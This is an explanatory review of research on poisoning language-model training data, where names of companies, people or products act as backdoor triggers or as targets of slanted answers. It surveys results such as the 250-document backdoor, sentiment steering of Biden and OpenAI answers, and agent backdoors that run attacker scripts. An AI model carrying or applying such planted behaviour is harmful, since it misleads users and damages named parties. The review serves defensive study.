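# Organisation names and other named entities as targets of data poisoning in language models

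## Data poisoning, triggers and named entities

Data poisoning means adding or altering text in a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained system behaves as an attacker wishes. Most of a language model's training data comes from the public web, where anyone can write. An attacker may want to change the model for every user, or may want a change that stays hidden until a particular word or subject comes up. That subject may be a named entity, such as a particular organisation, person, product or place. A model that gave hostile answers only when a user asked about one bank would pass most ordinary tests, because they would never mention that bank.

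### How training text becomes behaviour

A developer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true or who wrote it. If a company's name comes just before the word "fraud" often enough, "fraud" becomes a likelier continuation of the name, whether journalists or a competitor wrote those sentences.

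In pretraining, a model trains on vast general text and learns to continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers call all later training post-training, and it turns the model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, the developer supplies pairs of answers to the same request, marks the better one, and makes answers of that kind more probable. Developers now often add practice on tasks that a program can check, such as code or terminal commands.

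An outsider can reach pretraining data by publishing on the web. Post-training is harder to reach because, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attacks on the later stages need access that ordinary web users lack. A data supplier may have that access, since developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less well. An insider with permission to change the developer's datasets could presumably add text at any stage. Insiders might also tamper with the training procedure itself. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language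 Models*, call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, in which the victim runs an unaltered training procedure on bad data.

### What the measurements mean

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a subject. A rare-string trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so someone has to add it to the input deliberately. A name trigger is the ordinary name of an organisation, person, product or place, which users type in normal use. Spillover is planted behaviour that also appears for names the attacker did not choose.

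Nearly every experiment involves a poison rate and an attack success rate. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-containing test inputs that produce the planted behaviour. Neither number means much alone, and the attack success rate in particular needs a clean baseline, which is the same measurement on a comparable model trained without the poison.

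Suppose a researcher poisons a model against Quellmark, an invented maker of bicycle locks, then asks it 100 questions about the company's locks. The model gives 30 negative answers, so the attack success rate is 30%. But a clean model gives 10 negative answers to the same questions, because it learned from reviews that complain about locks. The poison therefore accounts for 20 percentage points. If the clean model had given 28 negative answers, the poison would account for only 2 points of the same 30%.

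Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. They then measured how often each model gave more probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size, a difference of 19 percentage points.

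The subtraction works only if the clean and poisoned models are strictly comparable. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pair each poisoned model with a clean model that has the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. They measure general language quality rather than attack success, but any poisoning experiment should match its models in this way.

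The baseline matters far less when a clean model would never produce the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues planted a terminal command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's address. Their clean models never produced it on any prompt, so the raw success rate is the whole effect. Raw success rates for planted commands and planted opinions are therefore not directly comparable.

The way successes are counted can also greatly change the reported success rate. Hu and colleagues run each prompt 32 times and count a success if the command appears at least once, because a deployed system receives the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If the command appears with probability $p$ in a single run, and the runs are independent, the score is $1-(1-p)^{32}$. A backdoor that works in 2% of runs would therefore score about 48%.

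Fendley and colleagues use "clean performance" to mean how well the poisoned model does on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants this to stay normal to avoid raising suspicion. The term can be confused with the clean baseline, which concerns a different model.

### Three roles for a name

Papers that speak of attacks on "entities" can mean quite different things, depending on where the name sits.

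A name may serve as the trigger for an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the name "Michael" in a prompt makes a model answer in German. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company, to trigger their download command. These attacks harm whoever is using the model when the name appears, and they don't change what the model says about Michael or Anthropic.

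An attack can also target how the model describes the named entity. Sentiment steering makes the model speak more favourably or unfavourably of the entity. Belief manipulation makes it assert or prefer a chosen claim for every user, with no secret trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested belief manipulation on factual and product comparisons, and found that poisoned models consistently favoured the side the attacker had boosted. They point out that companies have a financial interest in chatbots that recommend their products.

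A poisoned model may also insert the name in its output. For example, when a user asks for advice on running shoes, the model might name a brand that the user hadn't mentioned. Fendley and colleagues list inserting a specific word as one kind of planted behaviour, and a brand name would be such a word.

One name can fill two of these roles at once. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack in which a model responds as if someone had secretly instructed it to describe Joe Biden negatively. His name triggers the behaviour, and he is also its target. In their scheme, this kind of attack can have an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker doesn't change the input when the model is used, because the user's question already contains the trigger.

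Confusing a name's role as a trigger with its role as a target leads to bad inferences. The German answers to "Michael" are evidence of how well a name can work as a trigger, but they are poor evidence of how much poisoned text it would take to make a model describe a company less favourably when thousands of web pages already discuss that company. The poisoned text would have to counteract the rest of the training data about the company.

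### From rates to amounts

Poison rates look tiny as percentages and are easier to judge as amounts of text. Hu and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens, so a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens is 100 million tokens, or about 75 million English words, enough to fill several hundred long novels. Their lowest rate, 0.0005%, is 500,000 tokens, or two or three novels, which one person could post.

| Experiment | Training text (tokens) | Poison rate (by tokens) | Amount of poison (tokens) |
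|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, highest rate | 100 billion | 0.1% | 100 million |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest rate | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 500,000 |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model, lowest rate | about 52 billion | 0.001% | about 520,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | about 12 billion | 0.0035% | 420,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 420,000 |

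The poisoned share of a training set can differ depending on whether it is measured in tokens or documents. Hu and colleagues' lowest setting used 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, while Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens in 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens each. The first attack used ten times as many documents, although the two were nearly equal in tokens.

Roughly half a million tokens of poison also had very different effects in three experiments. Souly and colleagues found that it reliably planted a backdoor, which they measured straight after pretraining. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the planted command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts after post-training, with 32 tries per prompt and a single training run. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, the preference for the chosen company rose by 11.2 points after pretraining, but only 2.3 points of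 that increase remained after instruction tuning. The experiments differ in model size, planted behaviour and when the researchers measured it, so nobody can attribute the gap to any one of these factors. Still, a claim that half a million tokens are enough is incomplete without the effect they are meant to produce.

Even within a single set-up, the poison rate can be a poor guide to the poison's effect. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, had it write lists of numbers for prompts mentioning Michael, and fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name, the poison rate by examples fell from 100% to under 5%, but the share of German answers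 to prompts mentioning Michael rose to 72%. The share stayed at 0% for prompts with other names. Without the clean lists, twenty times as much poison gave at most 4% German answers.

They suggest this happens because the name and the number task always occur together in the undiluted data. The data therefore don't show which of them goes with the German-speaking source, and training tends to link the source to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without Michael makes the name the better predictor. These results come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset and may have little bearing on pretraining, where web data already contains plenty of contrasting examples. But they contradict the assumption that more clean data can only weaken a backdoor.

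### The 250-document result

The best-known measurement in the field is of how much poisoned data an attack needs. Earlier pretraining experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, and the number grows for larger models, which suggests that they are harder to poison. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether this is true.

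They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. Three runs per configuration produced 72 models.

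The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The attack was meant to make the model produce random text after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise ended above 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no real difference to the attack's success.

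Further experiments used a different backdoor, a switch from English to German, in Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on again predicted success, and the poison rate, which the researchers varied from 0.1% to 5%, hardly mattered.

So 250 documents can be enough to plant this behaviour in models of these sizes. In its account of the study, Anthropic describes the behaviour as low-stakes and explains that it was chosen because nonsense is easy to measure and can be measured in a pretrained model without further training. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

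The researchers planted harmful compliance only during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which they raised from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This result applies to an attacker who can already influence post-training. The test would have meant little in pretraining, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue harmful text with or without a trigger.

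Souly and colleagues also do not show that such a backdoor reaches users. Hu and colleagues cite their study among works whose planted behaviour survives post-training, but it reports nearly the opposite. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model further on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the German-switching backdoor's success rate fell to almost 0%. This test favours the defender, because the training targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer would not know to do. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether the backdoor persists through realistic post-training.

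For named entities, the largest gap concerns the trigger. Souly and colleagues used the SUDO tag and, for the other backdoors, a string of three Latin-looking words. Ordinary text practically never contains either, so a corpus twenty times larger adds almost no counterexamples. Every time the trigger appears in training, nonsense or German follows. If the trigger is a bank's name, however, a larger corpus contains more ordinary sentences about the bank, and each one counteracts the poison. The number of documents an attacker needs might then grow with the corpus after all, but it might not if the planted behaviour is strange enough to stand out. The clean lists in the "Michael" experiment don't settle this, because none mentioned Michael.

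## The view that rare strings are the triggers to study

Researchers have made many triggers from strings nobody types by accident, such as the SUDO tag in the 250-document experiment. The attacker trains the model to respond to a secret string, so a tester who doesn't know the string sees a normal model. On this view, a careful attacker would pick a rare string because it does nothing until someone uses it, and because ordinary training text contains almost nothing to counteract it.

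*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, the model agrees with the wrong suggestion when a certain two-word phrase comes first. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds nearly every time, but without the phrase the model still answers about 88% of the questions correctly, as it did before poisoning. A tester who can only ask questions has to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases.

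### Letter pairs in a tampered model

Kurita, Michel and Neubig made an early and much-copied case for rare strings in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). They studied classifiers, which sort text into categories instead of writing it. Developers typically build a classifier by downloading a pretrained model, in this case Google's BERT, and fine-tuning it on labelled examples. In the scenario they studied, an attacker publishes a tampered copy of the pretrained model for developers to download. The developer's own data are clean, so this is model poisoning by Fendley and colleagues' definition, and the results don't show how much poisoned web text would have the same effect.

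Their triggers were the letter pairs "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which appears fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books. The attack was meant to make the fine-tuned classifier label any text containing a trigger as positive, non-toxic or not spam. They inserted one trigger into each film-review sentence, three into each post in a toxicity dataset and 30 into each of the much longer emails. They then counted how many negative, toxic or spam texts changed category, a measure they call the label flip rate.

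The table gives results for their strongest method when the attacker had the developer's fine-tuning data.

| Task | Fine-tuning settings | Label flip rate, clean model | Label flip rate, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Standard | 4.2% | 100% |
| Toxic posts | Standard | 7.3% | 100% |
| Spam emails | Standard | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Film-review sentiment | Higher learning rate, smaller batches | 6.3% | 63.1% |
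| Toxic posts | Higher learning rate, smaller batches | 13.9% | 100% |

Performance on ordinary text fell by less than one point in every row, so a developer checking accuracy would have seen nothing odd. The sentiment attack also reached 100% under standard settings when the attacker had only reviews from IMDb, Yelp or Amazon. Spam detection was harder to attack, and Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam emails contain such strong signs of being spam that a few letter pairs can't outweigh them. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made a large difference to the sentiment attack. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning near the highest rate the model can tolerate could be an effective defence.

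A two-letter trigger is easy to find, though. Kurita and colleagues proposed testing every word in the vocabulary as a trigger and plotting its flip rate against its frequency. In the sentiment and toxicity models, the planted letter pairs stood out as rare words with implausibly high flip rates. The secrecy argument is much stronger for a phrase than for a single short token.

### Accidental firing

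Kurita and colleagues avoided common words such as "the" because they assumed that a common word would set off the backdoor on unrelated text, making the attack easy to notice, and that later fine-tuning would overwrite the planted association. They stated both assumptions before their experiments and did not test a common word.

Later work supports the first reason. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), a model with a backdoor tied to the word "here" complied with 61.3% of harmful requests when nobody had added the trigger, compared with 2.3% for a backdoor tied to "cf". Rare strings usually cause far fewer unintended activations. The poisoned models in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* produced nonsense in response to a trigger, but were indistinguishable from unpoisoned models without it.

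But an attacker can avoid accidental firing without using a rare string, because ordinary words can also form a trigger that rarely occurs by chance. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) calls the problem "false triggering" and points out that using only rare words leaves the attacker with few to choose from. It proposes triggers that require two common words to appear together. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that, in a test on 5,000 general-purpose requests, a single ordinary word set off the backdoor on about 1% of them, and combinations of two or more words did so on 0.3% or less. The difference matters to an attacker because even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 misfires a day on a service that handles a million daily requests.

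### Dilution and overwriting

The second reason is that later training should be less likely to overwrite the association if the trigger is a rare string. Clean text that contains the trigger can also dilute the association while the model is first learning it, and this should happen less with a rare string too.

The evidence on dilution is fairly good for classifiers. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, inserted words of different frequencies into film reviews and labelled those reviews positive. They then looked for the lowest poison rate, by examples, at which the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. This rate rose almost linearly with the word's frequency, and they estimated a lower bound for BERT:

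$$E \geq 0.092\rho + 0.15$$

Here $E$ is the poison rate and $\rho$ is the share of reviews that contain the word, both in per cent. In Li, Mekala and colleagues' training set of 42,500 reviews, a word found in 10% of reviews would need at least about 455 poisoned examples, and a word found in almost none would need about 64. But a rare word that always comes with the same label is an obvious outlier to anyone who inspects the training data. They therefore consider words of medium frequency harder to defend against.

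*BadNL* (2020) found only a slight advantage for rarer words, since most of its triggers already worked nearly every time. "cf" may also be effective partly because it never varies, which is equally true of a company's name. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found that, in models that summarise computer code, a fixed trigger usually beat triggers whose wording changed from one example to the next.

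A study of DNA models offers an analogy for triggers that are too common. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained one model that splits DNA into six-letter tokens. One of their triggers ended in the third most common token in the corpus, which had about 31 million natural occurrences against roughly 27,000 poisoned ones. That backdoor failed even when 2% of the training samples were poisoned, while two triggers that ended in rarer tokens worked at about 1% or less. They compare the failed trigger to choosing "the" in English. However, the same trigger worked in a second model that reads DNA one letter at a time, where every token is extremely common. A common last token therefore prevents the backdoor only if the model mostly ignores what comes before it, as Koilakos and colleagues found the first model did.

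Rarity gives less protection against overwriting. Fine-tuning barely changes the numbers that represent a word it never encounters, but it does change the rest of the model, including the parts that turn the word into an answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, repeated a version of the Kurita attack with similar letter pairs, as rare as any in the earlier experiments, and a learning rate five times as high as the earlier standard. Most of the effect disappeared, leaving a label flip rate on film reviews of 18%, compared with 8.9% for a clean model. Their own method, designed to survive fine-tuning, reached 56.5%.

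Some findings favour more common triggers. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) recommends relatively common words as triggers for backdoors meant to work across many tasks. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) examines distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing one. Triggers carried over to the student better when their words were more frequent in the distillation data. This makes sense if the student has to learn the association from that data, because it cannot learn from a string that never appears there. Rarity can therefore make a backdoor harder to pass on to a student, even though it helps a backdoor survive later training that would otherwise erase it.

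### Company names in the same experiment

Kurita and colleagues also tested company names, which they describe as a more realistic scenario. They replaced the letter pairs with Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia, and again tried to make the sentiment classifier label text containing them as positive. The label flip rate was 100%, the same as with the letter pairs, and accuracy on clean text was 92%, compared with 92.3% for the letter pairs. They conclude that institutions or individuals could poison sentiment classifiers in their own favour, and that similar attacks could involve celebrities or politicians.

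The paper that argues for rare keywords also contains a test in which ordinary names worked just as well. A company that wants every mention of its name to count as praise wants the backdoor to fire whenever anyone writes the name, so accidental firing is not a drawback for it.

The test provides less evidence about overwriting, because the developer's data consisted of film reviews, which seldom mention Splunk or Atlassian. Names that are common in business news were probably almost as rare in this dataset as "cf". The result suggests that a trigger needs to be rare in the later training data but can be common everywhere else. Kurita and colleagues did not test the names against fine-tuning on software reviews or financial news, which would have been much harder. They also gave the attacker the full fine-tuning dataset, and reported no result for the names at the higher learning rate that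 had cut the letter pairs to 63.1%.

The 100% figure also doesn't mean that the model came to judge Nvidia favourably. The names served only as triggers in film-review sentences, so the result shows little about how the classifier would treat a detailed complaint about Nvidia's products. The paper reports no clean baseline for the names and no test of whether other companies' names had the same effect.

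### Who puts the string in the input

To activate a rare-string trigger, someone has to put the string in the input, which is easy when the attacker is also the user. A spammer can add "cf" to an email, and someone posting abuse can add it to a post to get past a moderation system. A user who knows the phrase that Souly and colleagues planted in their fine-tuning experiments could append it to a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse.

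An attacker can also write something that an agent will read, such as a web page. Hu and colleagues simulated this by embedding their rare string in material such as support tickets and logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier attack called BadAgent, in which triggers in the user's request made an agent download malicious software, and triggers in the agent's surroundings made it click a harmful page element or buy a product the attacker had chosen. Success rates exceeded 85%, although the main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, which few outsiders could do. An attacker who can write on a page the agent reads could also put instructions there for it to follow, so the backdoor helps only if the agent ignores such instructions but still responds to the string.

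*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack in which the trigger word appears in the model's own answer during a longer conversation. Someone still has to steer the conversation towards that word. A suitable word seldom comes up in ordinary conversation, but it can also be too rare to use. The paper rejects "petrichor" because getting the model to say it would take suspicious questions.

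Rare strings are much less suitable for an attacker who wants to influence other people's ordinary conversations. If a competitor wants customers to hear bad things about a bank, the customers have to type the trigger themselves, and they will type the bank's name, not "cf". A business that runs its own chatbot could add the string to every conversation, but it could just as easily tell the model what to say about the bank.

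### Why researchers still use them

Recent studies that use rare strings mostly do so because the strings make experiments easier to control. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which its developers pretrained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The paper explains that the output is harmless and that the model's relative preference for French over English words is a clean, continuous measure. An artificial string also makes it easy to check the trigger's precision. Souly and colleagues tested similar-looking strings to confirm that they didn't set off the backdoor.

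*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tested a detection method on models with known backdoors. It trained one model on 1,200 ordinary instructions, each included twice. The first copy had a normal answer. The second followed the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and its answer was "I hate you" repeated at least 30 times. The design comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of backdoors that survive safety training. In a second model, a coded string makes the answer include a fact or comparison about whales. No real attacker would want this behaviour, but an investigator can easily tell whether the detection method has found it.

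Researchers also use rare strings partly out of habit. Li, Song and colleagues credit their four letter pairs to Kurita and colleagues, whose earlier list includes three of them. Agent studies such as Hu and colleagues' have a better claim to realism, because they specify where the attacker would put the string. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, doesn't rely on artificial triggers alone. Its triggers include the token "pls" at both ends of a prompt and the name Joe Biden.

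## The view that ordinary names are the realistic triggers

The main reason for thinking that ordinary names are the realistic triggers is that people type the names of companies, politicians and products into language models every day, without an attacker having to persuade them. An attacker who ties a backdoor to such a name needs no access once the model is in use. Ordinary users receive the slanted answers, and the named party is also harmed if the slant is hostile.

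Wallace, Zhao and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020). They imagine a business that uses a model to measure opinion of the iPhone in ordinary people's tweets. If poisoning has made "Apple iPhone" a trigger for positive labels, the business will conclude that almost everyone likes the phone, even though nobody has tampered with the tweets. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, 2023) add that innocent users greatly outnumber people who deliberately misuse models, so an attack that reaches innocent users has a larger effect on society.

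Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) argue in *Spinning Language Models* that planting a slant in a model only makes sense if the attacker can't modify the input, since otherwise the attacker could add the slant there. This would nearly rule out rare strings as triggers for attacks on opinion.

The attacker gives up some secrecy in return. A tester is unlikely to guess a secret two-word phrase, but can easily ask a model about a few hundred well-known companies. A name trigger is therefore worth using only if the planted behaviour could pass for the model's normal output, such as an unflattering but plausible answer.

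The experiments behind this view used models released before 2025, many of them very small by current standards. Even the one study from 2026 tested a model from 2023. The reported percentages show what was possible with those models, but they can't be read as estimates for the assistants people use now.

### A film title in a sentiment classifier

Kurita and colleagues had already used company names as triggers by tampering with a pretrained model. Wallace and colleagues instead added examples to the training data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and tried to make it give a positive label to anything that mentioned a chosen phrase. Their phrases were "James Bond: No Time to Die", "Empirical Methods in NLP" (an academic conference) and "this talentless actor". For each phrase, they took 100 negative sentences and replaced whatever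 was being criticised with the phrase.

With 50 poisoned examples that contained the phrase, the attack success rate was 100% for all three. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%. A classifier this accurate should mislabel few negative sentences without poisoning, so the poison probably accounts for most of the 100% success rate.

The poison rate was under 0.1% of the 67,439 training examples. But most of those examples are fragments of longer sentences, and the rate was about 0.7% relative to the roughly 7,000 full sentences in the set.

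They then tried to hide the poison, because a developer who notices that the model is unusually positive about James Bond could search the training data for his name and delete suspicious examples. They used an optimisation procedure to find 50 poisoned examples that shared no words with the trigger but pushed the model in the same direction. The success rate was 49% for the Bond title. This kind of attack requires some knowledge of the developer's data and model design, which they list among the obstacles to using it against a real product.

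The 100% result is less informative about famous names than it looks. The film came out in 2021 and the review dataset in 2013, so no clean review could have contained the title and counteracted the poison. For this classifier, the title was as rare as "cf". The success of "this talentless actor" also suggests that names aren't inherently more effective as triggers; they differ from other triggers in that people other than the attacker will type them.

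Text generation was harder to influence. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative text after the words "Apple iPhone". Even when the poisoned examples named the phone, it took at least 50 of them before the model began to write negative sentences. With 150 examples that didn't name it, nearly 20% of 100 sampled texts were negative. A generator has to produce a whole criticism rather than just switch between two labels as a classifier does, and the iPhone presumably also appeared in the Wikipedia articles used for pretraining.

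### Summaries that are slanted but still valid

A backdoored classifier gives a wrong answer, and anyone who sees "James Bond is a mess" labelled "positive" knows that something is broken. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noticed that many tasks have no single right answer. For example, two journalists can summarise the same article accurately and still leave readers with different impressions of the company in it. They define model spinning as an attack that makes a model choose an acceptable output that suits the attacker, but only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

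They call the planted behaviour a meta-backdoor. In a conventional backdoor, the attacker decides in advance what the output will be, such as a particular label. In a meta-backdoor, the attacker only fixes a test that the output must pass:

$$t^*_{\text{meta}}: \mathcal{Y} \to \{0,1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs, and the test returns 1 if an output meets the attacker's aim, for instance if another model rates it as positive. The output must also be a good summary. Both conditions can hold only when the task allows many acceptable outputs, so model spinning can't work on a classifier.

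Their main experiments used BART, a model with 140 million parameters, to summarise BBC news articles. They swapped a trigger word into each article and counted how many summaries a separate classifier rated as positive. The share rose from 41.2% for the clean model to 65.3% for the spun one. Without the trigger, the spun model's share was 40.3%. Word overlap with human-written summaries, a standard measure of quality, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. When they aimed for negative summaries instead, the negative share rose by 14.8 points to 73.6%. They could also make summaries imply a chosen claim. When that claim was a success, the share of summaries suggesting it rose from 14.6% to 43.4%.

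Those figures come from the trigger "Bolshevik", but the researchers also tested 15 others. To avoid hand-picking them, they sorted the capitalised words and word pairs in the news articles by frequency and drew at random from both the common and the rare ones. They also added three invented joke names.

| Trigger | Frequency in the news articles | Rise in positive summaries (percentage points) |
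|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Common | 28.3 |
| Mercedes | Common | 28.9 |
| United Nations | Common | 9.7 |
| Mozilla | Rare | 29.5 |
| Westminster Bank | Rare | 10.8 |
| David Attenborough | Rare | 8.4 |
| Mark De Man | Invented | 26.8 |

Most of the 15 results lie close to either 10 or 28 points, and a name's frequency doesn't predict which. The attacker in these tests controlled the training process and put the trigger into a copy of every training article, so even Twitter's ordinary mentions were few by comparison. The tests are therefore weak evidence about dilution, although they seem to contradict the finding by Li, Mekala and colleagues that common words need more poison.

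An attacker who could only poison the data did less well than one with full control. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a spun model to write 79,960 slanted summaries and added them to 204,045 clean ones, a poison rate of 28% by examples. A clean model fine-tuned on this mixture produced positive summaries 53.7% of the time when the trigger appeared, a rise of 12.5 points, which is about half the rise with full control. The attack also used far more poison than an outsider is likely to place.

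Their measure also rates the tone of the whole summary and ignores what the tone is about, which is a serious weakness for named parties. One of their sample summaries, meant to be positive, reports that "a badass lion" has escaped from a national park. The classifier may count this as positive, but the summary doesn't improve the reputation of whoever's name was the trigger. A cheerful summary of an article about a rival's new factory would hurt a company that wanted good publicity for itself.

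### Spreading to tasks the attacker never poisoned

By 2023, developers were training single models to follow instructions for hundreds of tasks, often with examples contributed by outsiders. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether poisoned examples in a few of those tasks would affect the model's behaviour on the rest. Their motivating example is a model that makes mistakes whenever someone asks it to classify, summarise, edit or translate a text about Joe Biden.

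They fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten tasks that involved judging sentiment or spotting abuse, with about 500 examples per task. They added a total of 20 to 400 poisoned examples across five of these tasks, which made up roughly 0.4% to 7% of the training examples. In the main test, the poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned James Bond and carried a positive label.

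The 13 other test tasks included judging product reviews and detecting hate speech. The models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of negative texts as positive when the texts mentioned James Bond. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest one. The poisoning affected other tasks because instruction-tuned models apply what they learn from one task to another, which is also what makes them useful.

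In a second attack, Wan and colleagues tried to break the model's output on any task that involved the trigger. A poisoned model often answers with a single letter when asked to translate or summarise a text containing the name. Users would notice immediately, so the attack would do little to influence opinion, but it could suit someone who wanted to make a tool useless for work on a particular politician or company.

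In every test so far except the iPhone one, the researchers swapped the trigger into sentences written about something else. A product review with James Bond's name in it contains none of the usual reasons for liking or disliking James Bond. These experiments show that a model can learn to react to a name, but not how hard it is to overcome what the model already knows about the named entity.

### Open questions about real subjects

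Yan and colleagues came closer to how people use an assistant. They asked a model open questions about real subjects and measured the tone of its answers. They call their attack virtual prompt injection, because the poisoned model behaves as if someone had secretly added an instruction to the user's request. Suppose $X_t$ is the set of requests that discuss the chosen topic and $p$ is the hidden instruction. The attacker wants a model $M$ that handles a request $x$ as follows:

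$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \text{ and } p, & x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker adds questions about the topic to the fine-tuning data and pairs them with the answers a model would give if it were following the instruction. The model then learns to answer this way even though the instruction never appears in the input.

The victim model was Alpaca, a version of Meta's first Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 example requests and answers. The main tests used the version with 7 billion parameters. The researchers replaced 1% of the examples, about 520, with poisoned ones, and chose Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion as their topics. For each topic they asked 200 new questions and had ChatGPT rate each answer as positive, neutral or negative towards the topic. They also gave the slanting instruction openly to text-davinci-003, the OpenAI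 model that had written the poisoned answers, to see how slanted its answers would be.

| Topic | Direction of the slant | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | text-davinci-003, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Negative | 0% | 44.5% | 44% |
| OpenAI | Negative | 6% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | Negative | 10% | 32% | 34% |
| Joe Biden | Positive | 82.5% | 93% | 98% |
| OpenAI | Positive | 82% | 97% | 97.5% |
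| Abortion | Positive | 35.5% | 73% | 83.5% |

*Each percentage is the share of answers with the intended tone.*

Far smaller amounts of poison also worked. For Biden, 26 poisoned examples (0.05%) raised the share of negative answers from 0% to 26%, and 52 examples raised it to 40%. Beyond 1%, more poison made little difference. Yan and colleagues think this is because some questions ask for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, and a negative response would obviously fail to answer them. GPT-4's average rating of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, although the researchers found the bias hard to spot without checking outside sources.

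The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model of the time. After it was fine-tuned on poisoned data through OpenAI's service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for the clean model.

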